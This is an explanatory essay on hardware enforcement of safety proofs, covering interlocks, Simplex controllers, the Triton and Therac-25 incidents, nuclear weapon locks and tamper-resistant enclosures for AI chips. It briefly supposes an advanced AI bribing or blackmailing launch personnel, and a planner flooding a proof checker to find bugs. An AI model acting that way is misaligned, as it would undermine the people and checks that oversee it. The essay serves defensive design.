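All these proofs treat a chip as a machine that moves between exact states of zeros and ones. A real chip has voltages that take time to settle. A weak power supply can make a circuit read a one as a zero, and a particle from a cosmic ray can flip a stored bit. If the checker stores its verdict as a single bit, one flip turns a rejection into an acceptance. If the motor switch instead requires a fixed 32-bit pattern, and a rejection stores the opposite pattern, all 32 bits would have to flip. This protects only the stored verdict, since a fault during the calculation can still produce the accepting pattern.

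Engineers can estimate how often random faults occur, but someone with access to the device can cause faults on purpose. A chip may also differ from its verified design. Tegmark and Omohundro list this gap between the model and the physical device among their unsolved problems. They want a method for calculating how far a device can depart from its digital description and turning the result into a practical limit on its behaviour.

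## Connecting the check to a machine, as industrial safety controllers do

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and something has to keep the machine's motor from running after a rejection. Factories already do this with much simpler checks. On a metal press, an interlock is a switch in the motor's power circuit that closes only when the guard door is shut. Opening the door or cutting a wire breaks the circuit and stops the press, whatever its control program is doing.

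Larger plants use safety-instrumented systems, which Rausand describes in *Reliability of Safety Systems* as consisting of sensors, a small computer called the logic solver, and devices that act, such as valves or brakes. An ordinary controller runs the process, and the separate safety system acts when a measurement passes a limit. The safety system must act whenever there is real danger and never otherwise. On the warehouse vehicle, the proof checker replaces the logic solver.

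### Where to put the check

No path to the actuator may bypass the check, so the vehicle's builder has to trace everything that can turn the wheels. Besides the cable from the planner, this might include a remote-control handset, a service port on the motor controller, and a software update that replaces the motor controller's program. Each must either go through the checker or be unable to move the vehicle.

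*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example in which neural networks controlled a pendulum and a small rover. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts, kept the network on one side and the motors on the other. The network could only propose commands, and software on the safe side decided whether to carry them out. The rover's laser scanner was also connected to the safe side, so the safety software didn't depend on the network's side for distance readings. This arrangement avoids the need for a second computer but adds the hypervisor to the trusted computing base.

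### Choosing a safe state

After a refusal, the machine should end up in what IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, calls the safe state. This is easy for a press, which only needs its power cut. It is nearly as easy for the vehicle if springs apply its brakes and electric current holds them off, because the vehicle then stops even when its battery dies.

An aircraft can't stop in the air. Rausand notes that some equipment has a safe state only while something keeps controlling it. In that case the fallback is a program that needs working sensors, power and control surfaces, and all of these become part of the trusted computing base.

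Many robots fall between these cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that is carrying a mug when its safety system blocks the next movement. The robot could set the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. A fallback can also have stages. In *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025), a wheeled robot switches from a neural network to a less precise but more robust controller, and shuts down only if that controller also fails.

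### How often safety devices fail

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that people rarely need, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the average probability that the function fails when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives these ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
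|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the vehicle has an emergency stop that develops dangerous faults at a rate of *λ* = 10⁻⁶ per hour. Nobody notices such a fault until the yearly test, *T* = 8,760 hours after the last one. The probability that the device has failed by *t* hours after a test is about *λt*. This rises from zero to *λT* over the year, so the average is *λT*/2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range.

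The builder now adds a second device, and either one can stop the vehicle. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed is about (*λt*)², which averages *λ*²*T*²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. That would be SIL 4. But some faults hit both at once, for example when water gets into the cabinet that houses them. If 5% of the faults are of this kind, the average has two parts:

- independent faults: (0.95*λT*)²/3 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵
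- shared faults: 0.05 × *λT*/2 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

The total is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is within SIL 3, and shared faults account for about 90% of it. The second device makes the stop 18 times more reliable, compared with 170 times if the devices failed independently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that a backup should work differently from the main system, because identical copies share design faults.

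The 61508 Association also calculates the probability of failure for a whole shutdown system with three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. The total is about 1.3 × 10⁻³, of which the valves contribute about 81%, the sensors 18%, and the electronics less than 0.2%. Correcting for faults that the yearly test misses, among other things, raises the total to 3.4 × 10⁻³. If the vehicle is similar, a perfect proof checker would hardly change how often worn parts cause an accident, because brakes and sensors wear out much more often than logic circuits fail.

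These figures are for a device that acts rarely. A checker that must approve each command works all the time, so the standard counts its dangerous failures per hour instead. The standard also sets requirements for how people specify, build, test and modify a safety system, because a design mistake has no failure rate.

### Why the figures don't cover an attacker

An attacker who can disable one device can usually disable an identical one. The shared fraction then rises from 5% to 100%, and the second device adds no protection. Even 4.4 × 10⁻³ would be too optimistic, because it assumes that the fault and the emergency coincide only by chance. An attacker can disable the brakes and then send the vehicle towards a wall. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) explains that engineers can calculate a bound on the risk from random error because it has a rate, but they have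 no such rate for an adversary.

In 2017 attackers broke into the office network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, moved from there to the industrial network, and installed the Triton malware on the plant's safety controllers. These were Triconex controllers, which Schneider Electric makes to shut a plant down in an emergency. The malware altered the controllers' built-in software in memory. According to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, it used a flaw that the manufacturer hadn't known about. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

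Triton gave the attackers full remote control of the safety system. They could have left the plant without protection and then caused an emergency. Instead, bugs in the malware made several controllers detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. Investigators found the malware while looking for the cause of the shutdown. The attackers later got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. Schneider Electric released a fix in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

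A proof checker on those controllers would not have stopped Triton if the malware could overwrite the checker. The controller would also have to reject any new program without a proof, and the software enforcing this rule would have to be free of the flaw. The FBI recommends simpler measures, including a separate network for safety systems, locked cabinets, and an alarm whenever the key switch that allows reprogramming is in the "program" position. The vehicle's builder could go further and make the checker's program impossible to change over any network.

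### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Investigators later found related faults in the Therac-20's software, but these had injured nobody because that machine still had its interlocks.

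AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification, and left out software errors. After some of the accidents, the company told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. The eventual remedy included a hardware circuit that, as Leveson and Turner explain, detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse, whatever the software does.

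The vehicle should keep a simple bumper switch that cuts the motor's power on contact, though someone who has proved the checker correct may be tempted to leave it out to save money. The switch still works if the proof rests on a wrong assumption. Interlocks can also hide faults, as they did on the Therac-20, so somebody should investigate every time the bumper switch operates. In *The Therac-25*, an article written 30 years later, Leveson warns that software now often controls the hardware backups themselves.

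The Therac-25 accidents were unusual in that they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner say that most accidents involving computers come instead from wrong or missing requirements, which a proof about the code doesn't catch.

### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

The Simplex architecture, also called runtime assurance, can keep a machine running where an interlock could only stop it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler one that engineers can show to be safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers use this architecture for AI because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

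The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the machine. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum stands upright on a motor-driven arm and falls over without constant correction. Their module calculates an index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and the simple controller should be able to recover it from any state below 1. The neural network controls the motor until the index reaches 1. The simple controller then takes over until the index falls to 0.1, and the gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. In one test, a push made the network lose control, and the simple controller brought the pendulum back upright.

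Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. The whole loop, including the neural network, took up to 3.98 milliseconds, within its limit of 4. But the module looked only at the current state, so a single bad command could in principle have taken the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues say that a module should predict the next state, but they left this out to save time and because their safe region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but an attacker would look for a command that caused it.

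The most demanding test so far involved a fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a system called Guardrails to a modified F-16 in September 2024. It supervised a human pilot, though its designers also intend it for AI pilots. The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. Guardrails keeps calculating how close the aircraft would come to its limits if the turn began at that moment, and from this it gets a number *λ* (no relation to the failure rate above). The aircraft then receives

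(1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command.

Far from the limits, *λ* is close to 0, so the pilot flies normally. It rises to 1 at the boundary.

The pilot tried to break the limits on altitude, position and acceleration. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, although the acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the minimum altitude, and the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. If the 14 test points count as independent trials, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost one in five. The case for Guardrails therefore depends mostly on its mathematics, which in turn depends on the model of the aircraft.

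Air forces already use a switching system of this type. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) classifies the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as a Simplex design. When it predicts that a jet will hit the ground, it levels the wings and pulls up.

Learned controllers make the switching decision harder when nobody has an exact model of the machine. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large neural network. The monitor collects evidence over many steps and locks the arm's brakes when it has enough. Of 180 runs with faults, 83 left the safe region without the monitor and 19 with it, and the monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults. In most of the failures, the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Reducing failures by about three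 quarters is useful against accidents, but an attacker could choose faults that act this quickly every time.

### What a proof checker would add

In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the control step already works like the decision module and the simple controller, because it acts by itself when the state approaches a breach. The proof checker lets the complex controller justify a command that a fixed safe region would forbid.

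For example, the vehicle's earlier limit of about 2.08 metres per second assumed braking of 2 metres per second squared, the weakest with any permitted load. Suppose an empty vehicle always brakes at 3 metres per second squared or more, the contract's model includes this fact, and a trusted scale shows that the platform is empty. The planner can then prove that about 2.46 metres per second is safe with the same 1.5 metres of clear floor. The builder could instead add this exception to the decision module, but the trusted code would then grow with every new fact about loads, slopes or other vehicles, as it would with a safety filter.

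The obligation also covers every state a command may lead to, which closes the gap in the pendulum's decision module. But the machine still needs a fallback for when no valid proof arrives, and the fallback must be safe without help from the planner.

### Delay and false refusals

The pendulum's loop has only 4 milliseconds for everything, including proof checking. Checking the four-line proof in the earlier example would take an estimated 0.4 milliseconds, but the small Lean proofs would take 24 milliseconds or more on the vehicle's processor, which is too slow. A practical design would use a fast decision module to approve ordinary commands and require proofs only outside the module's safe region.

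Every safety system also refuses some safe commands. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a Simplex system can permit only what its certified safe region covers. They therefore adapt the region to circumstances while the robot runs. Even rare refusals can cause frequent stops. If the planner sends 20 commands a second and the vehicle wrongly stops after one in 100,000, it will do so about every 80 minutes.

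Stopping is not always the better choice either. *RESCUE* (2026), which tested monitors on simulated robots, argues that an alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it and acting leads to a better outcome than carrying on. Its calculation uses the monitor's actual false-alarm rate, which may differ from the rate its designers aimed for.

Industrial safety systems reduce false stops by voting. If either of two devices can stop the machine, a fault in one can cause a needless stop, so a system can instead use three devices and require two to agree. On the earlier figures, this raises the probability of a dangerous failure only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is still SIL 3. Voting is riskier for proof checkers, because if two out of three can approve a command, an attacker has to fool only two, and Kumar's double exploit showed that one proof can fool two checkers.

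### Operators who bypass the check

People disable safety devices that get in their way. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by the German statutory accident insurers, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022, mostly from workplace safety specialists. On average, they estimated that safeguards had been disabled on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17.2%. Just over half said a superior had known about a case in their company, and 25.7% reported an accident caused by a disabled safeguard.

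For an earlier study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) questioned about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the experts estimated that protective devices were bypassed on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The decline may be real, but the two figures are hard to compare because both are estimates and the later survey recruited people through trade fairs and social media.

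People disable safeguards mostly for practical reasons. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents said people often do so for troubleshooting, and about half named setting up and repairs. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) explains that many machines, including new ones, have no safe way to do these jobs. Management also matters. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected in companies that tolerate the practice, compared with 22.9% in those that don't.

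A technician who needs to move a stalled vehicle could bypass the checker by running a short cable from the planner to the motor controller, and the proofs would then have no effect until somebody removed the cable. The builder can make this less tempting by writing a maintenance mode into the contract. This mode might let the vehicle move at 0.25 metres per second without a new proof for each command while the technician holds down a button. At that speed the vehicle needs only about 7 centimetres to stop.

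## Using nuclear weapon locks as a precedent

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from working until somebody enters the right code. The people who operated the weapons worried that a safeguard would stop them doing their job. The lock's designers therefore had to satisfy two requirements, which specialists call "always" and "never": the weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never work otherwise. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US land-based missiles, still describes its task in these terms.

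The requirements conflict because every condition a weapon must meet before it works is another thing that can go wrong in a war. If a weapon works 98% of the time without a lock, and the code reaches its crew 95% of the time, the weapon works only about 93% of the time with the lock. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

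### American bombs on allied aircraft

In late 1960, members of Congress inspected NATO bases in Europe. In Germany and Turkey they found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with working American bombs, and the only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called this "just a token custody", according to the record of a closed hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He feared sabotage, espionage and a "Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control.

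Others also worried that weapons could be seized. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020) recounts that during the Berlin crisis of 1961, a task force judged the safeguards on weapons under US control adequate but recommended more protection for those assigned to allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way.

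Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for a lock in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Each is technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single mentally ill person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle.
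4. Make weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seizes them.

Wiesner thought existing measures met the first aim at least partly. The fourth aim would need a weapon that destroyed itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one. He still recommended the available equipment as good enough for a crash programme. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces.

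Someone still has to decide who holds a lock's code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, even the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then use the weapon as quickly as before. Taylor, a general who advised Kennedy, noted that the locks' developers needed to know which level of command would have the code.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted locks for some weapons in Europe but not for those entirely in American hands. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American troops might be unable to use their own weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. This was a reasonable fear. Holifield replied that one base had been relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

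### From combination locks to coded switches

The first PALs were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later ones had four, so that two people could each know half of the code. Next came electromechanical switches, which crews unlocked with a portable device or, in some aircraft, from the cockpit. More recent models take six or twelve digits. They also accept several codes, so one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons while the others stay locked.

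The change took decades. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no PAL. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had mechanical locks.

Designers attached early PALs to a weapon's electrical circuits, then realised that an intruder might bypass the lock, so they moved the lock deep inside the weapon. They also limited the number of attempts, because somebody with unlimited guesses will eventually find the code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so somebody with ten guesses has one chance in 100,000.

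As a further defence, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory worked from 1961 on weapons that permanently disable themselves when somebody tampers with them, rather than on an indestructible lock. A disabled weapon has to go back to the factory. This design favours "never" over "always", because an intruder who can't use a weapon can still disable it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the same risk for the self-disabling parts in their proposal.

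Other parts protect against accidents. A crash or fire can send stray electricity through a weapon, so designers surround the firing circuit with a barrier. A "strong link" in the barrier lets power through only after receiving a specific signal that is very unlikely to occur by chance. The weapon also cannot fire without its "weak link", a part that fails early in an accident, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail while the strong links still hold.

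Designers expect one strong link to fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. The official requirement is one in a million, so they use two links. As with the vehicle's emergency stops, multiplying their failure rates is justified only if the links fail independently. The PAL's code must be secret because it protects against people, but the signal that opens a strong link doesn't have to be, because the link protects against accidents.

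Outsiders can't easily judge how well PALs would resist an expert, because the designs are classified. In the 1980s, specialists believed that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't detonate a modern weapon without the code, but there is no public test of this belief.

### The dispute over eight zeros

Tegmark and Omohundro use missile locks as an example of bad security. They write that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. They cite a page by Global Zero, a campaign against nuclear weapons that was co-founded by Bruce Blair, the source of the claim. According to the National Park Service, Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, including as a launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles.

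Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, describes a conversation with Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s. McNamara was sure he had had locks installed on the Minuteman force. Blair told him that the locks were there, but that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had set all the combinations to zeros. The launch checklist included a step for crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled a digit other than zero.

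The House Armed Services Committee asked for an explanation. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military denied ever using a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, that is, to prepare it to accept a launch command. Blair stood by his account and, according to Commonplace Facts (2020), called the reply misleading at best.

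Blair (2015) then published his evidence:

- A manual in force in June 1973 says that the code switches are at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist has a crew member turn the enable switch but never mentions entering a code.
- In the manual of March 1978, the crew must first enter an unlock code. Blair says that no earlier manual in the series, which goes back to 1962, mentions one.
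- SAC's own history for 1977 explains that it had to remove the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

SAC's history is the strongest of the three, because SAC wrote it long before the dispute. It shows that until the change, crews had the code they needed to enable their missiles, though it doesn't record that the code was eight zeros. The 1973 manual shows eight zeros, but only for normal conditions. For what happened during a launch, Blair relies on the checklist and his own memory. The denial may depend on whether a setting that everyone knows counts as a code. Either way, the lock did not prevent a crew from acting without orders.

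The figure of 15 years is less certain. Blair's service and the 1973 manual cover only the early 1970s. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles until a feasibility report was ready, so the missiles probably didn't all have locks from 1962. The evidence better supports about 15 years without a code from outside than 15 years with a code of eight zeros.

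SAC had a reason to prefer readiness. Blair (2014) cites secret studies that concluded a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Presidents had therefore given senior commanders authority to launch under certain conditions. If Washington alone had held the codes, the same few weapons could also have made the missiles unusable.

Blair had been warning about terrorists, but in his 2015 account the change in 1977 happened because SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would have more shifts, so SAC decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so SAC needed a lock to compensate. The armed forces had similarly accepted PALs in Europe because locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them.

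### Countries that relied on custody and procedure

The United Kingdom relied mostly on trusted officers. The Royal Air Force armed its last nuclear bombs, which it retired in 1998, with a simple metal key and no code. Britain's remaining nuclear weapons are on submarines, whose crews can launch without a code from shore. Several people have to act together to launch, and a sealed letter from the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Britain is small, and an attack that destroyed London could also destroy a code held only there.

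American submarines also operated without PALs for decades. Launching a missile required several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. Thieves and foreign troops could hardly reach the weapons, and radio contact was unreliable, so a code would have added less protection and more risk of failure than it did for weapons in Germany or Turkey. Even so, the Navy later added a coded control system.

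Custody of nuclear weapons depends on the loyalty of the people who hold them. In April 1961, when French generals rebelled in Algeria, France detonated a nuclear device at its test site there, by some accounts to keep it out of the rebels' hands. People also become lax about procedures in ordinary times. Blair says that Minuteman crews had slept on duty long before SAC allowed it. He also obtained an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 nuclear weapon incidents from 2009 to 2013, which included equipment failures and some intentional violations of safety rules.

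None of these countries is publicly known to have had an unauthorised nuclear detonation, so the record can't show whether locks or procedures are safer.

### Authorisation and proof of compliance

The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for Minuteman missiles, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. A correct code shows that the order came through the proper channel, but not that it is lawful or wise. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, argues that a president who ordered a strike without good cause would probably succeed, especially if it was a pre-planned strike on a recognised adversary. The order would have valid codes, and the command system was built to carry out such orders quickly.

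A proof, by contrast, shows that an action obeys a rule but not that anyone with authority wanted it. Suppose the warehouse vehicle has 1.5 metres of guaranteed clear floor, so 1.8 metres per second is safe and 2.5 is not. An intruder can send commands and write proofs but doesn't know the supervisor's code.

| Command | Code lock | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor orders 1.8 metres per second | Accepts | Accepts |
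| Supervisor orders 2.5 metres per second | Accepts | Rejects |
| Intruder orders 1.8 metres per second | Rejects | Accepts |
| Intruder orders 2.5 metres per second | Rejects | Rejects |

The intruder could therefore steal the vehicle by driving it out of the building at a safe speed. To prevent this, the builder can require both a code and a proof, or write a clause that accepts only signed commands. Proofs needn't be secret, because a copied proof supports only the statement it proves, whereas anyone who learns a code can use it for a harmful command.

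Tegmark and Omohundro want provable contracts to replace the launch rules that soldiers now carry out, because an advanced AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people involved. A contract could easily require signatures from several officials, which would make bribery harder but would still only check that the launch was authorised. A rule such as "launch only if the country is under attack" would require proof of a fact about the world, and that proof would depend on warning sensors, which have given false alarms.

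### What carries over to proof-gated devices

Several lessons apply directly to the warehouse vehicle:

- The builder should put the checker's switch inside the sealed motor controller, because somebody could bypass a separate box on the cable.
- The vehicle should respond to interference as it does to a dead battery, by stopping with its brakes on.
- Operators are more likely to accept a check that gives them something in return. The warehouse might like proofs because they let an empty vehicle drive faster than a fixed limit would.
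- Inspectors need to examine the settings. McNamara knew about the locks but not about the zeros. The equivalent for a proof checker is a rule that every command satisfies, such as a speed limit of 100 metres per second. The checker would work perfectly and reject nothing.

The strict limit on attempts used in nuclear weapon locks does not suit a proof checker, because trying again doesn't make a false statement provable and an honest planner will often send a faulty proof. But a flood of strange proofs should trigger an alarm, since it could mean that the planner is looking for a bug in the checker.

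AI safety hardware would also have to work at a much larger scale. The Minuteman force grew to 1,000 missiles, with ten per launch centre, so SAC could fix the whole force by replacing the panels in about 100 centres that it owned and guarded. There are millions of AI chips and robots, and they belong to many companies and governments, which would first have to agree on the rules and on who controls the keys.

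Guards protect nuclear weapons day and night, so a permissive action link (PAL) has to resist tampering only until they arrive. The owner of a warehouse vehicle can keep it in a workshop for years, and may want the speed rule removed more than anyone else does. The checker therefore needs its own protection against tampering, as do commercial chips that hold secret keys.

A PAL also only has to check whether a code is correct, and it rarely has to do so. The vehicle's checker may have to run 20 times a second, and each result depends on distances, loads and brakes. At that rate, even rare false refusals would soon give the vehicle's operators the same complaint as SAC.

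## Protecting the checker from physical tampering

The owner of the warehouse vehicle can open the motor controller and replace the checker with a chip that accepts every command. A proof about the original checker doesn't prevent this. The builder can use a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows visible traces of being opened, or a tamper-responsive one, which destroys the controller's keys before anyone gets inside.

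*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines both kinds for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Its design, FlexHEG, puts one or more accelerators in a protected enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what they do.

### Seals, meshes and sensors

The simplest layer is a seal that breaks or visibly changes when somebody opens the case. People who monitor nuclear materials use seals together with cameras that run day and night, and Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly easy to adapt to data centres. People can apparently defeat some older seals, such as ones from the Cold War, but doing this secretly to thousands of accelerators in a building full of cameras would be hard.

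A conductive mesh can detect a hole while somebody is still making it. Thin metal traces wind back and forth through the wall of the enclosure, and a circuit continuously measures their resistance or capacitance. If the traces are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart, a round hole 0.3 millimetres across cuts through at least one trace, wherever it is. In the worst case, it removes most of the width of one trace, the gap beside it, and the full width of the next trace.

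Some attacks don't require a hole in the enclosure. For example, briefly disturbing the supply voltage can make a device accept start-up software with an invalid signature. The processor can repeat important checks and compare the results, and sensors can monitor for abnormal voltage, laser light, radiation, and high or quickly changing temperatures. Another type of sensor measures the pattern of radio waves inside the enclosure, which changes when a foreign object enters. Researchers have tested a prototype, but only against metal probes.

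### Erasing keys

The usual response to tampering is zeroisation, which means erasing the secret keys. Without them, a device can't sign messages or read its encrypted data. A battery keeps the tamper sensors running when somebody unplugs the device. The device should also erase its keys when the battery runs low, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run out.

The device has to finish erasing the keys before the attacker reaches them. If the mesh is 5 millimetres from the chip and a drill advances 10 millimetres per second, the device has half a second, which is plenty for a sensor that reacts within a few milliseconds.

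A device can also avoid storing a key by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), which calculates the key from tiny manufacturing irregularities that differ between units. Most PUFs measure memory cells, but one could protect the enclosure without a battery by measuring the electrical properties of a mesh in its wall. Damage to the mesh would change the measurements, so the device could no longer calculate the right key.

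Petrie and Aarne list several weaknesses. Calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to defend against the drill, so the device might still need active sensors. The key also has to pass through wires and registers (small stores inside the processor) whenever the device uses it, and an attacker with the right instruments could read it there. The designer can try to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without destroying the PUF. The measurements also drift slightly with temperature and age. The device has to correct for this drift, so it will also correct for the effect of a very small intrusion.

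### Destroying the chip

Erasing keys protects secrets, but the chip may still work. An owner who wants to escape a rule could open the enclosure, lose the keys, and keep using the accelerator without the guarantee processor. Designers could prevent this by encrypting firmware that the accelerator needs, so that it can't start without the key. But if many accelerators use the same firmware, an attacker needs only one unencrypted copy, which a single employee of the manufacturer could leak.

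Petrie and Aarne therefore consider three ways to disable the accelerator permanently:

- Capacitors charge up during normal use and send a destructive voltage through the chip when the sensors detect tampering. A builder could add these to an existing accelerator.
- Antifuses are tiny switches that close once and can't reopen. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and work only while they are in the right pattern. They have to be part of the chip's original design.
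- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could sit on the chip's surface and melt important parts. This is the most experimental option.

Such measures make sense for accelerators because the chip is the valuable part, and an owner who destroys it gains nothing. A motor controller is cheap by comparison, so a vehicle's owner could throw away the sealed one and install an ordinary one, however good the seal was. The builder could make this more expensive by sealing the motor and controller into a single unit, which would force the owner to replace both.

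### Choosing between evidence and response

Tamper evidence works against people who want to hide what they did. Suppose a company has promised not to alter its 100,000 accelerators but secretly opens 1,000 of them. If inspectors examine 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one that was opened. If they overlook half of the broken seals, they have to examine about 600 for the same chance of noticing one.

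Sampling works for AI chips because training a large model takes many of them. It doesn't work for the vehicle, because someone who alters one vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 can hurt people with it before the next inspection. A seal and a monthly inspection may still be enough if the main worry is an employee who tampers with the checker to work faster.

Tamper evidence also fails against an owner who doesn't mind being caught. A state that openly leaves a treaty can break every seal in its data centres and keep using the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne conclude that tamper-evident enclosures are enough to verify past use, but that a credible promise about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the accelerator.

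Other people also need to find out about an attack so that they stop trusting the device. Each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and somebody would investigate any accelerator that stopped.

### FIPS 140 and the devices at its highest level

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store secret keys and calculate with them. As SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes, independent laboratories test the modules, and the US standards institute NIST certifies them together with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The standard has four levels, which differ in physical protection roughly as follows:

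| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary construction; a program alone can qualify |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of keys when somebody opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection and response all around the device, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices on sale, all from IBM and Private Machines. They may have meant three IBM coprocessors, the 4767, 4769 and 4770, and Private Machines' ENFORCER R1. NIST's *Certificate #3164* lists the 4767 at Level 4, and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists the 4769 at the same level. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes the ENFORCER R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that erases its secrets as soon as somebody tampers with it.

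That count is now out of date. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for the IBM 4770, expired on 21 September 2026, when all remaining certificates under FIPS 140-2, the standard's previous version, lost their active status. In mid-November 2026, NIST's active list had 754 certificates and named none of these four devices. It included a successor, the ENFORCER R2, certified on 9 November. *Private Machines Inc*, a page in the CybersecTools product directory, says the company designed it for Level 4. NIST's list doesn't give levels and leaves three entries unnamed, so it doesn't show how many Level 4 devices there are today.

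US government agencies can no longer rely on a certificate when they buy new equipment once it has expired, though expiry doesn't make the device weaker. Certification is also slow. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the ENFORCER R2 was waiting for review in September 2025, 14 months before it received its certificate.

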